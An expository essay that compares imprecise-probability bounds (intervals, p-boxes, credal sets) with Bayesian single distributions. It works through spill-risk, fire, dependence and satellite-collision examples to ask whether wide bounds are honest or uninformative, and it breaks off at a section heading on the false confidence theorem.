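# Are Wide Bounds from Imprecise-Probability Methods Honest or Uninformative?

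## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

Imprecise-probability methods describe uncertainty with ranges: an interval for a quantity, upper and lower limits on a probability, or a band within which a probability distribution must lie. Risk analysts use these methods when they think the evidence does not justify a single distribution. They carry the ranges through a calculation, and the resulting range is often very wide. Supporters call the width honest. Bayesian critics, who hold that a person's uncertainty should always be represented by one probability distribution, call it uninformative and say it leaves out what the analyst believes. The dispute matters most where inputs span orders of magnitude, as they do in estimates of catastrophe from artificial intelligence.

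Suppose an analyst needs to know what fraction of a spilled chemical will reach a river, and the evidence shows only that the fraction lies between 0.01 and 1. The analyst can report that range or choose a distribution over it. Under a uniform distribution, where every value in the range is equally likely, the chance that the fraction exceeds 0.1 is 91% and the average fraction is about 0.5. Under a log-uniform distribution, where the fraction is as likely to fall between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1, the chance is 50% and the average is about 0.21. The evidence does not favour either distribution. Reporting only the range avoids choosing between them, but then the chance of exceeding 0.1 could be anything from 0% to 100%.

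Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, start from almost exactly this situation. They trace the habit of choosing the uniform distribution to Laplace, who argued that any other choice would express extra information about which values are likelier. They reply that the uniform distribution also expresses extra information, because an analyst who does not know the probabilities has no reason to think they are equal.

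### The vocabulary

Aleatory uncertainty is variation in the world, such as which face a die shows on the next throw. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the die is loaded, and evidence could in principle reduce it. Scott Ferson, a risk analyst who did much to develop the bounding methods, calls these two kinds variability and incertitude in *Uncertainty*, his 2014 slides for a United States biosecurity board. The spill involves both, because the fraction varies between spills with the weather and the soil, and the analyst does not know the pattern of that variation.

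A precise distribution is a single probability distribution for an uncertain quantity, such as one sixth for each face of the die. Analysts often draw it as a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the quantity is at or below each value. A probability box, or p-box, consists of a lower and an upper cumulative curve, and the analyst asserts that the unknown true curve lies between them. If the analyst knows only that the fraction for the spill lies between 0.01 and 1, the p-box is a rectangle, and any curve that rises from 0 to 1 inside it is possible. Suppose the analyst then learns that the average fraction is 0.2. Ferson and colleagues show that, for any value x below the mean, the probability of falling at or below x cannot exceed (max − mean) / (max − x). At x = 0.1 that is 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%, so the chance of exceeding 0.1 is now at least 11%. This limit holds because if more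 than 89% of the probability were at or below 0.1, the average would be below 0.2 even if all the rest were at 1.

A credal set is the set of all probability distributions that the analyst does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. In an example from Walley's *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (1996), someone will say only that the home team in a football match probably won't win, that a win is more likely than a draw, and that a draw is more likely than a loss. The credal set for these judgements consists of three extreme distributions and every mixture of them. One extreme splits the probability equally between a win and a draw, another gives a win 1/2 and a draw and a loss 1/4 each, and the third gives every result 1/3.

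The lower and upper probabilities of an event are its smallest and largest probabilities in the credal set. For a home win they are 1/3 and 1/2. Vacuous bounds exclude nothing. For example, someone with no idea what colours of ball an urn holds might put the probability of drawing red between 0 and 1. The same report can be vacuous on one question and not on another. The analyst's range for the spill is informative about the fraction, since it rules out 0.005, but it is vacuous on whether the fraction exceeds 0.1.

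### What each side holds

Peter Walley, a mathematician and the field's best-known theorist, accepts the rules of probability when someone has precise numbers, but he objects to requiring those numbers in every case. When there is little information about an event, he argues, any precise probability for it is inappropriate, and he asks how anyone would settle on one for the urn. The theory he rejects interprets a probability as a betting rate and assumes that a person always has a single rate at which they would take either side of a bet. Walley calls this assumption the "Bayesian dogma of precision". He replaces the single rate with two prices, the most a person would pay for a bet and the least they would sell it for. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, illustrates the idea with a ticket that pays one euro if some statement is true. A person might buy the ticket at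 up to 30 cents, sell it at 70 cents or more, and have no commitment in between. Walley accepts that the more imprecise the probabilities are, the more often they leave a person unable to say which of two actions is better.

Some of Walley's allies merely allow a rational person to have an imprecise degree of belief, while others sometimes require it. Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, places James Joyce in the second group. On Joyce's view, it is a mistake to assign a probability of exactly 0.35 to snow in London on a New Year's Day years from now, because the evidence is too slight to support that figure.

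The opposing case goes back to the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. In Wheeler's account of his scheme, you name one price for each ticket, which pays €1 if its statement is true, and an opponent then decides whether you buy or sell. If you price "rain tomorrow" at 70 cents and "no rain tomorrow" at 50, the opponent makes you buy both, so you pay €1.20 and get back €1 whatever the weather. Only prices that obey the rules of probability protect you from a sure loss of this kind. The argument is strong for anyone who has agreed to name a single price, but it does not by itself show why they must, and someone with separate buying and selling prices can also avoid sure loss.

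The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley relied on more than bets. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, proposes measuring uncertainty as we measure length, by comparison with a standard. The standard is an urn of N balls, R of them red. You adjust R until drawing a red ball seems to you exactly as uncertain as the event in question. Your probability is then R/N, and for a given N only one value of R can meet this condition. He concludes from this argument, de Finetti's and several others that probability is "the only satisfactory expression of uncertainty". He knew Walley's work and called it a fine critique, but thought the pair of numbers an unnecessary complication, since he had never met a problem that a single probability handled badly and a pair put right. He also doubted that people are ever truly ignorant about a real quantity, and challenged anyone to name an example.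 Someone who understands what "the fraction of the spill that reaches the river" means, for example, already knows something about rivers.

Lindley thinks people have precise probabilities even when they can't find them, just as there was a distance to the moon before anyone knew how to measure it. Walley denies that there is usually any such number to find. He draws a comparison with Aristotle's lifetime, which we might bound by 400 and 300 BC. Historians can tighten those dates, but the lifetime will still be a span of years. I find this the clearest statement of their disagreement, because it shows that a range is an unfinished measurement on Lindley's view but can be a complete one on Walley's.

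Ferson and his co-workers differ somewhat from both Walley and Lindley. In *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, Ferson and Ginzburg (1996) recommend probability theory for variability and interval arithmetic for ignorance, and warn that using the wrong method for either can give erroneous results. Their p-boxes enclose a real distribution, the variation from spill to spill, whereas Walley's ranges usually enclose no hidden true value. Lindley used probability for both variability and ignorance, and he recognised that the main objection to Bayesian statistics was its use of probability for unknown parameters.

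### A short history

Doubts about single numbers are older than most of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the logician George Boole, who wrote in 1854 that it would be "unphilosophical" to claim that the strength of an expectation can be measured by any numerical standard. It also quotes John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence can lower the probability and still give us a firmer basis for it. Frank Ramsey in 1926, de Finetti, and then Leonard Savage in 1954 argued for precise probabilities. C. A. B. Smith in 1961 and Peter Williams in the 1970s reworked de Finetti's bets with separate buying and selling prices, and Walley developed the idea at length in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Ferson and Ginzburg's 1996 paper brought a related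 concern to engineers and risk analysts. By 2003, Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues had surveyed ways to build p-boxes from data and theory, in *Constructing probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures*.

### What "honest" and "uninformative" can mean

Ferson and colleagues describe their bounds as "honest about what is known and what is unknown", meaning that the analyst asserts no more than the evidence supports. By that standard, the range for the spill is honest but the uniform distribution is not. However, an analyst who answers "between 0 and 1" to every question about probability also always meets the standard, because it does not penalize saying too little.

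People also call a bound honest when it contains the truth. This is separate from respecting the evidence, and a bound can have either property without the other. If every study of past spills supports a range of 0.01 to 1 and the fraction this time turns out to be 0.004, the analyst respected the evidence but the range was still wrong. Ferson and colleagues guarantee that the bounds on the output enclose the true answer if the model is correct and the bounds on the inputs enclose the true input distributions.

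A Bayesian is more likely to use "honest" to mean that the analyst states what he or she believes. De Finetti had a scoring method that encourages this, and Lindley notes that it has been used to train weather forecasters. The penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.2 expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying so and 0.25 for hedging at 0.5. There is no agreed equivalent for probability ranges, and Mahtani cites an argument by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that no rule for scoring ranges can make the candid report uniquely best.

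"Uninformative" is just as ambiguous. In its strictest use it means vacuous, and few published bounds are that bad. More often it means that the bounds fail to settle a decision, which depends less on their width than on where they lie. Suppose a precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of an accident is above 5%, a figure decision analysts call the action threshold. Bounds of 20% and 90% settle the decision despite being very wide, because both are above the threshold, while narrow bounds of 4% and 6% leave it open because the threshold lies between them.

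The remaining complaint is that bounds discard knowledge the analyst has. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Walley (1999) returns to the football match and supposes that the person reports only the lower and upper probabilities of each result. Those intervals no longer capture the judgement that a win is more likely than a draw, because they allow a distribution that the original judgements excluded, with a win at 1/3, a draw at 1/2 and a loss at 1/6. A bet that gains one unit on a win and loses one on a draw could not have a negative expected value under the original judgements, but under the intervals its expected value could be as low as −1/6. A p-box can lose information in the same way, since some of the curves that fit the box for an average of 0.2 have a different average.

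Walley's remedy is to keep the whole credal set, or something richer, rather than only its summary. This doesn't help when the analyst never put the knowledge into the set, which is the omission that bothers Bayesians. Our analyst may have seen enough rivers to suspect that small fractions are more common than large ones, but may leave this out because no study supports it. A defender of the range can call the report honest, meaning that it keeps to the documented evidence, and a critic can call it uninformative, meaning that it omits the analyst's judgement. These two claims are compatible, but the defender and the critic disagree about what the analyst should have reported. For Lindley, a probability is a person's own belief given what that person knows, so a distribution that favours small fractions is honest if the analyst believes it. Ferson and colleagues would first want to see evidence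 for favouring them.

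## How ranges are carried through a calculation and why the result is wide

Few risk estimates depend on a single input. To estimate the risk that a spill causes illness in a town downstream, an analyst might multiply six fractions, such as the share of the spill that reaches the river. If the evidence shows only that each fraction is between 0.01 and 1, the risk could be anything from one in a trillion to a certainty. All the width of the answer in this six-factor chain comes from ignorance about the inputs. Other bounds are wider than the evidence requires because of how the analyst did the arithmetic, and nobody can defend that extra width as honest.

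### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic finds the smallest and largest results that the inputs allow. Gray, De Angelis and Ferson (2021), in *Towards Puffin*, a paper on software that adds uncertainty to existing programs, give the four basic rules:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [smallest of ac, ad, bc, bd; largest of ac, ad, bc, bd]

[a, b] ÷ [c, d] = [smallest of a/c, a/d, b/c, b/d; largest of the same four], if [c, d] does not contain 0

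Subtraction pairs opposite ends of the ranges, because the smallest difference is the smallest first number minus the largest second one. Multiplication requires four products only because some of the numbers may be negative. In an example from Ferson (2018), in *SIPTA Summer School*, one quantity lies between 2 and 4 and the other between 3 and 5, so their sum lies between 5 and 9. This result does not imply that 7 is likelier than 5. The rules also require no assumption about how the two quantities are related, since they allow every pairing of values.

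For other functions, the ends of the input range reliably give the ends of the output range only if the function always rises or always falls. The exponential always rises, so the exponential of [0, 1] is [1, 2.718]. The sine of [0, π] is [0, 1], because the sine starts at 0, rises to 1 in the middle of the range and falls back to 0. An analyst who checks only the ends of a range can miss most of the uncertainty.

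### When two events may be related

Probabilities of events bring in a further unknown. Even exact probabilities for two events do not settle how often both happen. In the 1930s the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out the limits:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper limit holds because two events cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. The lower limit holds because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess.

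Suppose a pump fails with a probability between 0.2 and 0.25, and its alarm with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, so the probability that both fail is between 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. With no assumption about how the failures are related, the Fréchet bounds are [0, 0.25]. The lower bound is the case where the two never fail together, and the upper bound is the case where the alarm fails every time the pump does, as it might if both ran off the same power supply.

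Fréchet bounds are sometimes tighter than this. If two events have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the probability that both occur is between 0.7 and 0.8, and it is 0.72 if they are independent. But when events are rare, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is the probability of the rarest event, however many other events must also occur.

### Carrying a p-box through a model

When an input comes as a p-box, the analyst can cut it into intervals and go back to interval methods. Schöbi and Sudret (2016), in *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, call this the slicing algorithm. Write L for the lower cumulative curve of an input and U for the upper one. The analyst first divides the probability scale, from 0 to 1, into slices. A slice that runs from c to d has a mass of d − c, and it corresponds to this interval of input values:

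[U⁻¹(c), L⁻¹(d)]

Here U⁻¹(c) is the smallest value at which the upper curve reaches c. No distribution inside the box can reach c at a smaller value, and every distribution inside it has reached d by L⁻¹(d).

In *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, Iskandar (2026) works through an example about testing imported animals for disease. The cost of an outbreak lies between 5 and 20 million, with an average of 10 million. Iskandar cuts the p-box for this cost into twenty slices, each with a probability of 0.05. The slice from 0.15 to 0.20 becomes an interval of 5 to 11.25 million, and the top slice becomes 9.47 to 20 million. The intervals overlap heavily because the average alone does little to constrain the shape of the distribution.

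The analyst next takes one slice from each input. Together these slices mark out a cell, a block of possible input values, and the analyst finds the smallest and largest outputs of the model M anywhere in it:

y_low = min M(x) and y_high = max M(x), for x in the cell

Each cell also needs a mass. If the inputs are independent, this is the product of the masses of its slices, m₁ × m₂ × … × m_K. After doing this for every combination of slices, the analyst adds up the masses to get the p-box of the output:

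lower curve at y = total mass of the cells with y_high ≤ y

upper curve at y = total mass of the cells with y_low ≤ y

A cell counts towards the lower curve only if all its outputs are at or below y, and towards the upper curve if any of them could be at or below y.

Ferson has a small example that can be done by hand. Quantity A has three slices, each with a mass of 1/3, which give the intervals 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. Quantity B also has three, which give 2 to 8, 6 to 10 and 8 to 12. Adding them produces nine cells:

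| | B: 2 to 8 | B: 6 to 10 | B: 8 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 1 to 3** | 3 to 11 | 7 to 13 | 9 to 15 |
| **A: 2 to 4** | 4 to 12 | 8 to 14 | 10 to 16 |
| **A: 3 to 5** | 5 to 13 | 9 to 15 | 11 to 17 |

If A and B are independent, each cell has a mass of 1/9. Four cells lie wholly at or below 13: the three in the first column and the one that runs from 7 to 13. All nine cells start below 13. The chance that the sum is at most 13 is therefore between 4/9 and 1.

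If the analyst doesn't know how A and B are related, the masses of the cells become unknowns too. Iskandar uses optimisation to find the masses that push the output curve as low as possible, then those that push it as high as possible, while every row and column keeps its original total. Both problems are linear programs, which computers can solve exactly. In Ferson's example, the analyst can move all the mass out of the cell from 7 to 13, but the first column must still hold 1/3, all of it at or below 13. The lower limit therefore drops from 4/9 to 1/3, so the chance that the sum exceeds 13 could be as high as 2/3 rather than 5/9.

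### How much the assumption of independence matters

In Iskandar's herd example, allowing for dependence between inputs widens the result only a little. The infection rate and the outbreak cost have p-boxes, while the two measures of the test's accuracy have precise distributions. If all the inputs are independent, the chance that the expected loss exceeds 3 million is between 0 and 47.7%. Leaving open how the disease inputs relate to the test inputs raises the upper limit to 52.5%. Smaller differences in his comparison are hard to trust, because dropping the assumption that the two accuracy measures are independent lowered the upper limit from 47.7% to 47.5%, when it should never narrow a bound. This is presumably because his algorithm samples those measures at random. Most of the width is present even with full independence, where the p-boxes put the median loss anywhere between 0.31 and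 2.91 million. A comparison run with precise distributions for every input gave 1.43 million.

Ferson's estimate of the chance of an uncontrolled fire turns out very differently. Such a fire needs an ignition source, abundant fuel, late detection and a failed suppression system. He has only partial information about most of these, such as a range of 0 to 0.05 and a most likely value of 0.03 for abundant fuel. If the four are independent, the average chance of a fire is between 0.00006 and 0.0012. With no assumption about dependence, the average is between 0 and 0.04, so its upper limit is more than thirty times higher. The highest possible chance also rises, from 0.011 to 0.05, which is the highest probability of abundant fuel. The fire looks rare under independence because all four probabilities are multiplied together, whereas Fréchet's upper limit is the smallest of the four.

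"Independent" is also ambiguous once probabilities are ranges. In *Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop*, Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues describe four versions of independence that are equivalent for precise probabilities but differ for imprecise ones. Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If you toss it together with a second, separately made coin whose chance of heads has the same range, the chance of exactly one head lies between 0.32 and 0.68. It reaches 0.68 only if one coin's chance of heads is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2. If you toss the first coin twice instead, the tosses are still independent, but they share one unknown chance p. The chance of exactly one head is then 2p(1 − p), which lies between 0.32 and 0.5. An analyst who treats the two tosses as tosses of separate coins therefore gets an unnecessarily wide range.

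### Why products spread so far

The chain's twelve orders of magnitude follow from a simple rule. If every factor is positive, the lower limit of the product is a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ and the upper limit is b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ. Dividing the second by the first and taking logarithms gives

log₁₀(upper / lower) = log₁₀(b₁/a₁) + log₁₀(b₂/a₂) + … + log₁₀(bₙ/aₙ)

Multiplying ranges adds their widths, measured in orders of magnitude. Each factor in the six-factor chain spans two orders, so the product spans twelve, from 10⁻¹² to 1.

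Probability distributions spread more slowly. The variances of independent quantities add, so their standard deviations combine in quadrature, like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

s = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Suppose each factor in the chain has an independent log-uniform distribution. The base-10 logarithm of a factor is then uniform between −2 and 0, with a standard deviation of 2/√12, or 0.58. For six factors, the standard deviation of the sum is √6 × 0.58, or 1.41. The central 90% of the product covers about 4.7 orders of magnitude, from roughly 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Longer chains widen the gap between the two methods. With 24 factors, the interval quadruples to 48 orders, while the 90% range only doubles, to about 9.3.

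The product reaches the ends of the interval only when all six factors are at their lowest or all are at their highest. Under independent distributions this almost never happens, but interval arithmetic uses no probabilities, so it can't give these cases less weight. Much of the narrowing that comes from using distributions is due to independence rather than the log-uniform shape. If the six factors had the same log-uniform distributions but always took the same value, the central 90% of the product would cover 10.8 orders of magnitude, nearly the full width of the interval. This could happen if one unknown fact, such as how toxic the chemical is, pushed every factor the same way.

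Multiplying the six factors is correct, however the steps are related, if each factor is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If the factors are instead the overall probabilities of six separate events, multiplying them is correct only if the events are independent. Without that assumption, the Fréchet bounds are 0 and 1, so even the limit of one in a trillion no longer holds.

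### Width that the evidence does not require

Interval arithmetic can give too wide an answer when the same quantity appears twice in a formula, as a does in y = (a + b)^a. In 2002 Sandia National Laboratories held a workshop on a set of small test problems for uncertainty analysts. One of them, later published in *Challenge problems* (Oberkampf, Helton and colleagues, 2004), was to determine what can be said about y when a lies between 0.1 and 1 and b between 0 and 1.

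Take (a + b)^a, with a in [0.1, 1] and b in [0, 1]. Applying the rules one operation at a time puts a + b in [0.1, 2]. Raising this to a power between 0.1 and 1 gives a range from 0.1¹ = 0.1 to 2¹ = 2. To reach 0.1, however, a would have to be 0.1 inside the bracket and 1 in the exponent. The true minimum has b = 0, which leaves a^a. The logarithm of a^a is a ln a, whose slope, ln a + 1, is zero at a = 1/e, or about 0.37, where a^a is 0.692. The exact range is therefore [0.692, 2], and nearly a third of the width of [0.1, 2] came from letting a take two different values at once.

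Ferson and colleagues report that almost everyone who answered this problem for the workshop's special issue gave the exact range, but two papers gave [0.79, 2], which is too narrow. Both appear to have used only the four corner combinations of a and b. The lowest value at a corner is 0.1 raised to the power 0.1, or 0.79, but the dip at 0.37 lies between the corners, just as the peak of the sine lay between its ends. Some methods that replace a distribution with a handful of discrete values also understate the uncertainty when a variable repeats, and Ferson and colleagues suggest that this could be a worse error in risk analysis than overstating it. Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times on randomly drawn inputs, avoids both errors if it uses the same draw of a in both places.

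Rewriting the formula sometimes removes the repeated variable. Gray and colleagues take a = [1, 2], b = [−1, 1] and c = [3, 4]. Calculating ab + ac gives [1, 10], while calculating the equivalent a(b + c), which uses a only once, gives [2, 10]. No rearrangement removes the repeated a from (a + b)^a, but the analyst can divide the range of a into pieces, apply the rules to each and combine the results. Using two equal pieces raises the lower limit from 0.1 to 0.28, and using ten raises it to 0.62.

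The six-factor chain has no such slack, since each factor appears once. But factors with different names can still depend on the same quantity. Suppose one factor is the fraction of days on which a sluice is open, another is the fraction on which it is shut, and all we know is that each lies between 0.01 and 0.99. Treating them as unrelated puts their product between 0.0001 and 0.98. But the two fractions must add up to 1, so the product lies between 0.0099 and 0.25, a range of 1.4 orders of magnitude instead of 4.

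Leaving out a known relationship widens a bound in the same way. Gray and colleagues multiply [2, 3] by [4, 5] and get [8, 15], but if low values of the first always come with high values of the second, the product lies in [10, 12]. The wider range is an artefact if the analyst knows about this relationship and leaves it out, but an analyst who doesn't know about it has no grounds for reporting the narrower one.

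The slicing in the p-box algorithm also widens the result. Take two independent quantities, each known to be uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that their sum is at most 0.95 is 45.1%. With ten slices each, the algorithm gives bounds of 36% and 55%, and with a hundred it gives 44.7% and 46.6%. Schöbi and Sudret also found that coarse slicing always made the bounds too wide in their examples. Finer slices require more computation, because the number of cells is the product of the numbers of slices. Iskandar notes that twenty inputs with only five slices each produce about 95 trillion cells, and the analyst must minimise and maximise the model in every one.

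### What "guaranteed" and "best possible" mean

Analysts call a bound guaranteed, or rigorous, if it encloses every output that the inputs allow. A guaranteed bound is also best possible if any tighter bound would exclude a possible output. For (a + b)^a, the interval [0.1, 2] is guaranteed but not best possible, [0.692, 2] is both, and [0.79, 2] is neither. If a report describes its bounds only as guaranteed, readers can't tell how much of the width is an artefact of the calculation.

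Even best-possible output curves can enclose distributions that no permitted inputs would produce, just as the p-box for an average of 0.2 encloses curves with other averages. Ferson also lists cases in which probability bounds analysis does not give best-possible bounds, including intricate dependence and Fréchet calculations that combine three or more quantities. These bounds are still guaranteed, but they are wider than necessary.

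The guarantee depends on the computer finding the smallest and largest outputs in each cell. This is easy for a product of positive factors and hard for a large simulation with many peaks and dips. One team at the Sandia workshop searched by random sampling, and Ferson and colleagues note that some of its answers fell slightly below the true maximum of 2. They add that the gap could matter if 2 were, for instance, a flashpoint.

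The guarantee also holds only if the input ranges are right. If five factors in the chain are really 0.01 and the sixth is 0.001, the true product is 10⁻¹³ and falls outside the bound. If the other five are really 0.1, the product is 10⁻⁸ and falls inside, even though one input range was wrong. A very wide bound can therefore contain the true value by luck, which is little evidence that the inputs were sound. Iskandar warns that biased evidence can produce misleading bounds however cautious the method.

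Vicki Bier, a risk analyst at the workshop, argued that an input interval from measurements or expert opinion may not contain every possible value. Many published intervals have only 95% confidence, meaning that the procedure used to produce them captures the true value 95% of the time. Ferson uses Fréchet's inequality to show that two such intervals are both right at least 90% of the time, three at least 85%, and six at least 70%. An analyst who treats six of these intervals as certain and calls their product guaranteed may therefore be wrong about at least one input up to 30% of the time.

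Finally, the formula may be wrong. The Sandia problems stipulated that the model was known exactly, but Ferson and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be the most uncertain part of high-profile problems such as climate change. In the spill calculation, a second route to the town, such as through groundwater, would add a risk that the six factors do not include, so the bound would not account for it however carefully the factors were multiplied.

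## The argument that precise distributions claim too much

Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, describes asking an email list for risk analysts what they could say about the product of two quantities, knowing only that one lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 respondents multiplied the ranges and got 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic method, and most of their answers described a Monte Carlo simulation with uniform inputs. If the inputs are independent, such a simulation gives the same range but puts the product in the middle half of it about 70% of the time. Ferson argues that nothing in the problem supports this concentration, since the product might always be 0.06 or always be 0.2.

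The concentration is most harmful when someone reads it as a frequency. In another of Ferson's problems, an analyst multiplies two quantities. The first varies according to a known distribution with a median of 5, and the analyst knows only that the second lies between 0.2 and 0.3. A simulation that gives the second a uniform distribution produces a product below 1 about 15% of the time. But if the second is really 0.2, the product has a median of 1, so it is below 1 half the time. If a product below 1 means that a safety margin has failed, the actual failure rate is then more than three times the simulated rate.

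Ferson and Ginzburg argue that ignorance and variability need different methods. Variability has frequencies, which a distribution can describe. An analyst who uses a distribution for ignorance supplies frequencies that nobody has observed, and the calculation mixes them with real ones. Many analysts try to keep the two apart with a second-order Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each unknown quantity, simulates the variability with those values fixed, and repeats with new draws. Ferson and Ginzburg object that this often requires unjustified assumptions. The analyst still has to choose a distribution from which to draw the unknown values.

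### Four answers from the same six ranges

In the six-factor chain, each factor lies between 0.01 and 1, so the product could be anything from one in a trillion to 1. To get a single probability of illness, a Bayesian averages the product over a distribution for the factors, but the ranges do not determine that average.

Start with independent uniform factors. Each has an average of (0.01 + 1) / 2 = 0.505. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the answer is

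0.505⁶ = 0.017

A log-uniform factor has a lower average, because half its probability lies below 0.1:

(1 − 0.01) / ln 100 = 0.99 / 4.605 = 0.215

Six independent factors of this kind give 0.215⁶, or about 0.0001.

Now suppose that one unknown fact drives all six factors, so that they always share the same value x. The product is then x⁶, and the analyst has to average x⁶ directly. For log-uniform factors, the average is

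(1 − 0.01⁶) / (6 × ln 100) = 0.036

and for uniform factors it is

(1 − 0.01⁷) / (7 × 0.99) = 0.14

| Shape of each factor | Relation between factors | Average risk | Chance that the risk exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | Independent | 0.0001 | 0.14% |
| Uniform | Independent | 0.017 | 33% |
| Log-uniform | Always equal | 0.036 | 17% |
| Uniform | Always equal | 0.14 | 54% |

The highest average is more than 1,400 times the lowest, although the ranges are the same. Dependence matters most for the log-uniform factors, where it raises the average about 370-fold. A log-uniform factor exceeds 0.5 about 15% of the time, so six equal ones all exceed 0.5 that often, compared with only about once in 86,000 times for six independent ones. These high cases supply nearly all of the average when the factors are equal. The median risk is one in a million whether the factors are equal or independent.

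Dependence can also lower the average. Suppose the factors come in three pairs, and the two members of each pair always multiply to 0.01. Every factor can still be log-uniform, but the product is always 0.000001. An analyst who is certain that each factor is log-uniform but knows nothing about dependence could therefore defend any average from 0.000001 to 0.036. The dependence is between the analyst's errors about the factors, so it matters even when each factor is the probability of a step given the earlier ones.

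Ferson notes that independence was the default in most simulation software when he wrote, so an analyst could assume it without deciding to. He takes two lognormal quantities with medians of 2 and 5 and asks how often their product exceeds 14. Under independence the answer is 6.5%, but with no assumption about dependence it could be anywhere from 0 to 25%. Trying every possible correlation doesn't recover that whole range, because correlation captures only one simple kind of dependence.

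### What a prior is meant to report

A Bayesian can reply that a prior, the distribution a person holds before seeing the data, describes belief and needs no frequency data to support it, so none of these averages is a forecast of how often anything happens. Ferson partly accepts this. He allows that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single unknown number, but objects to it in risk analysis, where he thinks probabilities have to be frequencies. Ferson and colleagues make a similar concession about maximum entropy, a rule that generalises Laplace's choice by selecting the distribution that adds the least information to what the analyst knows. Its supporters do not claim that the chosen distribution describes real variation. Ferson and colleagues do not dispute that it is the best way to express ignorance in one distribution, but they deny that one distribution can express ignorance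 fully.

The charge of inventing frequencies therefore applies to an analyst who tells a regulator how often spills will cause illness, but not to one who states his or her confidence that the next spill will. The belief standard also gives a Bayesian grounds to reject some of the four answers. Using a uniform distribution for a factor means being 91% confident that it exceeds 0.1. Few people who give a range covering two orders of magnitude believe that, and those who don't shouldn't use the uniform distribution. On this view, the four averages reflect four different sets of beliefs, and the analyst should report only the average that reflects his or her own.

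A Bayesian can model dependence, for example by giving a 10% probability to one fact driving all six log-uniform factors and a 90% probability to the factors being independent. The average is 0.0037 with those probabilities, but it drops to 0.0005, eight times lower, if the 10% becomes 1%. The average therefore depends mainly on a percentage that most people would struggle to choose.

Bayesians also disagree about what to do when the analyst has no beliefs to report. In *Computing with Confidence*, Ferson, O'Rawe and Balch compare five priors that statisticians have proposed for estimating a probability in this situation. If a component survives ten tests, Haldane's prior gives an expected failure rate of 0, Jeffreys's prior gives 4.5% and the uniform prior gives 8.3%. After a thousand tests without a failure, the Jeffreys and uniform answers are both tiny, but the uniform answer is still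 about twice the Jeffreys answer. A Bayesian who knows something about the component would use a better prior than any of these, but that doesn't help an analyst who knows nothing.

Ginzburg and Ferson (2008), in *How humans deal with uncertainty in decisions*, add that Bayesian methods "don't distinguish ignorance from equiprobability". One person knows that half the balls in an urn are red, and another has no idea what share are red. Both may give a probability of 1/2 to drawing red. The complaint is fair if they report only that number, but their full distributions differ. After ten red draws in a row with replacement, the first person still gives 1/2, while the second, starting from a uniform prior over the share of red balls, gives 11/12.

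### When worse data make a collision look less likely

When two objects in orbit are about to pass close to each other, an operator must decide whether to move one of them. The operator estimates the miss distance from tracking data, spreads a normal distribution around the estimate, and calculates how much of the distribution falls inside a circle of radius R, the combined radius of the two objects. The objects collide if the true position is inside the circle. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) show in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that worse tracking data can make the calculated collision probability smaller.

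Suppose the estimated miss distance is 5R and the tracking error has standard deviation S. The collision probability is 0.2% when S is 1.6R and rises to 1.5% when S is 3.5R, as one would expect when the data become less certain. But it then falls to 0.12% when S is 20R and to 0.002% when S is 160R. The circle stays the same size while the distribution spreads over a larger area, so less of it falls inside the circle. Aerospace engineers call this probability dilution.

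Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the probability is only

1 − exp(−R² / 2S²)

which is 0.5% when S is 10R. The operator will therefore always be at least 99.5% confident that the objects will miss, whatever the data show. Balch and colleagues point out that tracking errors usually run to hundreds of metres, while satellites are metres across, so a ratio above ten is normal.

The calculation would be right if S measured real scatter. If two satellites are on a collision course and a faulty thruster gives one a large random push, they will probably miss. Tracking error changes only the estimate, not the satellites' paths. Ferson and Ginzburg's distinction applies here, and confusing real scatter with tracking error could destroy a satellite.

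Operators know about the problem and act on small probabilities. One NASA group treats any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. In the model of Balch and colleagues, using that threshold detects about 91% of impending collisions when S is 10R and 65% when S is 20R. Once S passes about 34R, it detects none, because no data could produce a probability that high.

Dilution can occur in the six-factor chain too. Suppose the study that ruled out values below 0.01 turns out to be worthless, so the analyst lowers the bottom of every range to 0.0001. With independent log-uniform factors, the average risk falls from 0.0001 to 0.0000016. The analyst now knows less but reports a risk about sixty times smaller, while the upper limit of the interval stays at 1. This happens when an analyst mechanically puts a log-uniform distribution over whatever range remains. A thoughtful Bayesian would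 not do this, since losing a study is no reason to start believing in tiny values.

### What the false confidence theorem proves

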